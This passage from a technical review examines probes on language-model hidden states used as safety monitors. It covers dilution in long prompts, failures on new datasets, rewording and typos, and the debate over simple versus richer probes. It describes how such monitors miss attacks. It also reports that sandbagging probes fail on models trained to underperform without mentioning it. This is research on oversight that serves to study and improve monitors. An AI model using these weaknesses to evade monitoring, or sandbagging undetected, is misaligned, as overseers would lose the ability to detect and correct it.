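The weighted errors don't quite follow the stated formula. The individual error rates reproduce them closely if missed attacks have a weight of 2, but not if they have a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 4.2% for rolling attention, 7.3% for ordinary attention and 12.3% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Rolling attention would keep its lead over both, but the linear probe would fall behind the moving average, which would have an error of 8.5%.

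### Long training data, automated search and deferral

The attention probe could handle long prompts when trained on them, but this training cost 22 times as much. One layer's states for a million-token prompt take up about eight gigabytes, at 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number. The training set therefore doesn't fit in the processors' memory, and the system has to keep moving data in and out.

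The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. Early in the run it rediscovered the hard maximum, with a learned weight for each head. The final design takes both the maximum and the minimum over the tokens and adds gates and extra penalties on the weights. The probes were trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score the candidates, so the rolling attention result is stronger evidence that a probe can generalise from short inputs to long ones.

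The differences among the best probes are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues resampled their 100 seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole selection. Rolling attention beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time and ordinary attention more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat the design from the search only 51% of the time. A version of rolling attention that switches to a hard maximum after training had a slightly lower error, 2.50%, but much wider error bars, so the researchers did not choose it for further tests.

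These error bars cover the choice of seed but not the limited number of test prompts. The published percentages suggest that there were 231 long attacks, of which ordinary attention missed 203, rolling attention seven and the design from the search eleven. (The rates for the probe with long training don't fit the same test sets, so its comparison with the others is approximate.)

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that sends a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash when its probe score falls between two thresholds. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The best thresholds were chosen on the test data, so the reported result may be slightly better than it would be in use. Sending more prompts to Flash than at these thresholds raised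 the error.

Protecting a probe against dilution slightly lowers its performance when test inputs resemble the training inputs. On public datasets with training and test data from the same source, median AUROC was 0.983 for ordinary attention, 0.979 for rolling attention and 0.951 for logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention may be the best choice where no large shift in inputs is likely.

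### Other evidence on long text

A better pooling rule can't help if the language model has already lost the signal. *LongGuard* (2026) studies language models that serve as safety filters. As harmless text grew around an unsafe passage, attention to that passage fell at the token where the filter makes its decision. When the unsafe text was repeated throughout the input instead, its share of attention was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. This suggests that dilution, not length itself, caused the drop in attention. A last-token probe depends on the same internal attention, so dilution could affect it even though it does no pooling. The choice of model also matters a lot. In the Gemini results, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of long attacks and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55% with the same prompt.

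The choice between a mean and a maximum matters less for inputs of a few hundred tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on model-written answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. Four detectors that combine many positions beat three that read a fixed position. Max pooling was significantly better than mean pooling for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but the two tied for the 70-billion-parameter version. An answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support, so the evidence was always denser than one request in a million tokens.

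### New topics and wordings

A change of dataset can hurt a probe's performance as much as a change of length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear support vector machines, which have a flat boundary like logistic regression, on the last token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless instructions called Alpaca. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sets, but the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

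A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. The probes also flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in a new set called Dolly. When the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the harmless ones in Dolly. These probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions, since their harmful training prompts were questions and their harmless ones were instructions.

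To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes for three of the models recognised only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o changed the structure of the cleaned prompts as well, the probes recognised 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the probes could have done well in training by relying on wording, without learning what makes a request harmful.

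The test with cleaned prompts may slightly overstate the problem, because the cleaned sets seem to include versions of prompts from the training data. A probe could have flagged these because they closely resemble harmful examples from its training.

More varied training data reduces the failures but doesn't prevent them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) combined 29 datasets, totaling 168,440 prompts, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of training. Accuracy was above 99% on familiar datasets. On the omitted ones, it fell to 77.5% for a last-token linear probe, 80.0% for a linear probe on the mean of the last 16 tokens, 81.0% for an attention probe and 82.1% for a hard-maximum probe. These differences between designs are modest given how much the scores varied with the dataset left out.

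Some probes transfer well. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that predict when a model will mix up which details in its input belong together. Without retraining, they predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed but the task stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues applied attention probes trained on general-knowledge questions to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice with 67.8% accuracy. Further training on 19 of the new questions made no difference, but that sample is too small to establish how much accuracy the probes lost on the new questions.

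### Typing errors

David and colleagues also tested whether ordinary typos disturb probes for harmful prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, a typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees. For comparison, the final states of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart. The effect faded to less than 15% of its initial size about ten tokens later.

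They then changed the test prompts in two ways. The first added a few errors in spelling, punctuation and capitalisation, mostly near the end and averaging 3.3 characters per prompt. The second put a typo in every second word. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
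|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP on each token, mean of all | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Hard maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A few errors near the end of a prompt hurt the last-token probe most because they affect the only hidden state it uses. A probe that averages over the whole prompt dilutes these errors, but errors spread over half the words still affect it. Probes that use attention or take the maximum over tokens can give more weight to tokens the errors affect less.

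The last-token probe can become more robust without a new architecture. David and colleagues had the model process a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and trained the probe on the state at the end of that text, where the effect of the errors had faded. The loss caused by errors fell from 12.0 points to 0.6, whereas training the original probe on prompts with errors left a loss of 3.7 points. The fixed text also raised accuracy on datasets omitted from training from 77.5% to 81.5%, about the level of the attention probe. The model discards the text before it writes its answer, so users don't notice it.

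### Do richer probes fail more often?

Adding a hidden layer to a probe at the same position makes little difference to its robustness. In tests by David and colleagues, a last-token MLP lost 12.5 points from a few errors, and the linear probe lost 12.0. Wang and colleagues tested a support vector machine, logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units on a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. All three were 99% accurate on familiar data and between 23% and 30% accurate on cleaned prompts. The MLP did better on rephrased prompts, with 90.2% against 82.7% for the support vector machine. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, however, the linear probe did better than the MLP on strictly held-out data, and giving it three neighbouring layers instead of one lowered its average AUROC by 0.008.

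Evidence on attention-based probes is also mixed. Bajwa and Poesio found that, for recognising high-stakes conversations, an attention-based probe scored slightly higher than the mean-pooled logistic regression on familiar data (0.996 against 0.993) but lower on real conversations (0.755 against 0.774). Attention-based probes did better in the transfer tests on diffusion models described earlier. Features of the probe-score curve helped most where simpler probes had failed on new data.

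*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* is the broadest test, covering more than 2,000 probes that predict how reliable a model's answers are. Robustness differed little between probe architectures, except that linear probes could be much less robust depending on how they were trained. The choice of layer mattered more than the architecture. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on datasets with short answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers by quality.

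| Method | Familiar data | Test dataset left out of training | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MLP, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Two-layer transformer on attention features | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The transformer matched the best MLP on familiar data but did worse than chance after training on other tasks. It also uses different inputs, so its extra capacity may not explain the drop. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also shows how much the inputs matter. On a new domain, AUROC fell by 0.299 for probes on hidden states and by 0.131 for a probe on the entropy of the model's attention. The trained entropy probe did no better there than a plain average of its inputs.

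The answer's probability, in the last row of the table, needs no training, so a change of training data can't affect it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* combines it with a probe, relying less on the probe and more on the probability the further an input lies from the training data. On short answers, the combination scored 0.61 when the test dataset was left out of training. After training on other tasks, it scored 0.57, the same as the answer's probability alone, so the probe no longer improved the score. On long answers, the combination scored close to chance under every shift.

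## What a probe's accuracy shows about the model

Researchers often use a probe's accuracy to draw conclusions about the language model, for instance that its answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning. Such conclusions are harder to defend with an MLP or attention probe, because the probe does some computation of its own and might derive the answer from information in the hidden states that the model never combines.

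Some researchers hold that only a simple probe can show what a model represents. Others reply that the aim is to extract information, so the most accurate probe is the right one. This disagreement began with probes for grammar, several years before researchers began using probes as safety monitors.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy at labelling parts of speech shows that the hidden states encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. If the states preserve everything in the text, a flexible probe with enough training data could learn any labelling from them. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

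They designed control tasks to measure this skill. The real task has 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it everywhere. If "ran" happens to get the tag for adjectives, then every "ran" in the training and test data counts as an adjective. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is

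selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its small lead on the real tags may come from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to regularise an MLP probe, did not.

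Hewitt and Liang tested a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. After they had tuned every probe design for selectivity, an MLP was still the most accurate. They accept that the simpler probe cannot extract some grammatical information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. However, a high control score isn't always due to the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses prompts to extract grammatical information from a model. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, even though the paper's other tests suggested that it learns little by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that hidden states contain nothing that helps with random tags.

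### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They measure what a state R reveals about a label T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data can't be lower than it. Therefore

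I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's loss

For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy H(T) is 3.61 bits, and a deep MLP on BERT's states had a loss of 0.23 bits. The states therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A less accurate probe would only give a looser lower bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the information in the states. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

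Pimentel and colleagues prove a limit on what the best probe can show. A model computes its states from the text, so the states can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If no two texts produce the same states, they can't contain less either. A perfect probe would then measure how well the text determines the label and reveal nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily the information can be extracted, but they leave open how to define ease of extraction.

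In a second paper, *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) propose reporting probes' accuracy alongside their complexity. They train many probes and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve of accuracy against complexity, and one model's states are better than another's if their curve is higher. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe fits its training data when the labels are shuffled.

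Looking only at the simplest probes gives absurd results. For parts of speech, a code that only identifies each word often did better than BERT's states, because a lookup table of words already gets 86% of English tags right. For full grammatical trees, which depend on the whole sentence, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for word vectors that ignore context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another alternative to selectivity, which measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the states.

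Nikankin and colleagues came close to measuring such a curve for probes on current models when they tested MLPs of different widths. An MLP with 16 hidden units was nearly as accurate as one with 4,096, which suggests that the MLP did not depend on a large capacity to memorise. A linear probe isn't necessarily simple by this measure. If each state has 4,096 entries, a linear probe without regularisation can fit any labels on up to 4,097 training examples, as long as the states are affinely independent. A test with shuffled labels may therefore not distinguish a linear probe from an MLP on a small dataset.

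### Present, easy to read or used

The two sides partly answer different questions. Information is present in the states if some function of them predicts the label. It is easy to read if a simple probe can learn it from a modest number of examples. The model uses it if changing it in the states changes what the model writes.

Othello-GPT's hidden states encode the colour of each disc, but linear probes read the board well only when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour. A probe may also easily read information, such as the prompt's length, that has no effect on what the model writes.

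| Question | Control | Result that supports "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the accuracy depend on more than the probe's ability to memorise? | random labels that follow a rule the probe could learn, such as one label per word | much lower accuracy on the random labels |
| Do the states add anything to the text? | a classifier that reads only the text, or test cases whose text doesn't reveal the label | the probe beats the classifier, or still works on those cases |
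| Does the model use the information? | changing the states while the model runs | the output changes as predicted, and more than after a random change of the same size |

A probe can be useful for safety monitoring if it detects a signal that reliably accompanies harmful behaviour, even if that signal plays no part in causing the behaviour. But if the monitor is meant to catch what the text doesn't reveal, the probe must detect information that isn't in the text.

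### Random labels when the probe chooses its steps

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words appear in the training and test data. An attention probe on a trajectory usually has one label for thousands of tokens, and each text appears only once, so it needs a different control.

Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer, and it reached 87.98% accuracy. As a check, they trained an attention probe on random labels, which reached 28.24%, close to the chance level they give of about 28%. They conclude that the real probe reads out information and doesn't perform extra computation of its own.

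The paper doesn't describe how it randomised the labels, but if each question got its own random label, the control can't support that conclusion. Nothing would connect the training labels to the test labels, so every probe would score at chance (about 28%) on new questions, even one that contained a second language model and solved each question from scratch. The result is still a useful check for errors such as test questions that leaked into the training data.

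A more informative control would label texts by a rule that the probe could learn, such as whether a text contains any word from a randomly chosen set. An attention probe might learn to search for these words, while mean pooling would dilute their signal by averaging over all tokens. The difference in accuracy between the two probes would indicate how much an attention probe can achieve through search alone.

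Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to steps for linear probes that read one state at a time. They had a model solve problems with a chain of thought and copied the state of each reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. If the second run gave the right answer, they labelled the state "recovering". Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

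Earlier states are more likely to be recovering, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For one, they gave each position in the chain a fixed random label, and the AUROC was about 0.61 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. For the other, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and the AUROC was 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. The states do contain information about their position, but position explains only a small part of the real probes' success.

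The counterpart for probes that read whole trajectories would be to shuffle labels among solutions of the same length. A probe trained on these labels could learn only how often solutions of each length succeed. This would test the earlier concern that some signals of wrong reasoning mainly reflect length.

### Is the probe reading the text?

Even a simple probe can rely on the wording of its input. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests linear probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In many test cases, the system prompt or the chain of thought reveals the behaviour. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

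Probes scored lower on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. The score for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. The additional training may have caused part of the drop by changing the states in other ways, but filtering also lowered the scores.

A control task would not have revealed this problem. A probe that detects an instruction to underperform, rather than the underperformance itself, can still have high selectivity because the states do encode the instruction. Apollo Research's lie detector has a similar problem, because the states it uses also depend on the system prompt, which tells the model whether to be honest.

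Attention probes may be more vulnerable, since they can learn to put nearly all their weight on the few tokens that reveal the behaviour. This is a guess, because the workshop study tested only linear probes.

The remedy is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In the earlier examples, Afzal and colleagues' probes beat BERT before the model had written anything, but Subhnil and colleagues' probe did only slightly better than a baseline using eleven text features. The baseline should be strong enough to use all the relevant information in the text, because a probe could beat a weak one just by using information that the text also contains.

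Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same partial reasoning and predicted R1's answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was far more accurate than Gemini early in the reasoning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the two improved at similar rates. But the researchers told Gemini not to solve the questions itself and to respond "N/A" if the reasoning didn't yet favour an option. The comparison therefore shows that the written reasoning had not yet revealed the answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer could be worked out from the question.

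When R1 is usually right, overall accuracy can't distinguish a probe that solves the questions itself from one that reads R1's choice. Questions that R1 gets wrong would be a better test, because the first probe would tend to predict the correct option and the second would predict R1's mistake.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Boppana and colleagues also cut off R1's reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. On the general-knowledge questions, its forced answer often matched its final answer from the start. This is better evidence than the random-label control that the early answer comes from the model rather than the probe, because R1 can produce it without a probe. But it doesn't show that R1 relies on the particular states the probe gives weight to.

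Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* steers a model by adding vectors to its internal activations when the model is uncertain how to continue. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 69.2% to 74.8%. The method also discards the uncertain sentence and generates it again, and the paper's ablations don't include a random vector, so part of the gain could come from the second attempt.

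Attention probes improved detection in this method but not steering. Across three mathematics and two coding benchmarks, the steered model averaged 65.3% with the attention probes and 65.5% with the linear ones. The paper considers this near-tie unsurprising because the probes only select which attention heads (parallel units within a layer) to steer, and a separate calculation produces the steering vectors. The scores therefore don't show that the attention probes' extra accuracy reflects information the model does not use. A fair test of that would steer along directions taken from each probe.

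Even a linear probe's weights may not show where the model stores a property. Suppose the first entry of a state is a signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although only the first entry contains the signal. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the states corrects for this. If signal and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the product is (1, 0).

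Mehrafarin and Konstas found this effect in their probes. The corrected direction was almost identical to the difference between the class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The raw weights' median cosine with it was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. They therefore steered with the means. For each question, they took the average recovering state, subtracted half the average of the other states, and rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen.

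These gains show that the states can strongly influence the answer, but not that the model had solved the problems. A state counts as recovering only if it leads to the right answer, so each direction was built using the known answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without steering. The probes did work on questions they had not been trained on. A pattern that probes can detect across questions therefore may not provide a direction that improves the answers to them.

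A weak linear probe doesn't prove that the hidden states have no influence on the answer. On a causal judgment task, the probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, yet directions built from the same states raised accuracy to 86%.

Researchers don't agree on which direction to use for steering. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* takes the difference between the means and corrects it for noise, which brings it closer to a classifier's weights. The corrected direction worked better than the plain difference on all five benchmarks. But the correction also helps determine how strongly to steer each state, so the improvement may not come from the direction.

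### What attention weights explain

An attention probe's weights show which steps it uses. With dot-product attention, a step's weight times its value is its exact contribution to the logit. If an MLP follows the pooling, as in Liu and colleagues' probe, this product is no longer the step's exact contribution.

A step's contribution doesn't show how much the logit would change without that step, because the remaining weights would grow to add up to 1 again. In trajectory B (1, 1, 1, 1), each step contributes a quarter of the logit, yet removing any one of them leaves the logit at 1. In trajectory C (0, 0, 4, 0), removing the burst lowers the logit from 3.79 to 0. Removing a step and running the probe again shows whether the step matters to the probe.

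An attention probe's weights don't show where in the text the evidence is. The hidden state at a full stop can summarise the whole sentence before it, so a high weight there doesn't mean that the probe responds to punctuation. Changing earlier words and recomputing the states would show which words affect the score.

The attention weights are even weaker evidence about the language model. The probe's query is trained after the model and plays no part in the model's own attention. A high weight marks a step where the probe can easily read the answer, but the model may rely on other steps to produce it. Mehrafarin and Konstas's method of copying states into a second run could be used to test this, by copying states with high and low attention weights and comparing how often each makes the model give the answer that the probe predicted. If there were no difference, the weights would explain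 the probe's prediction but not the model's answer.
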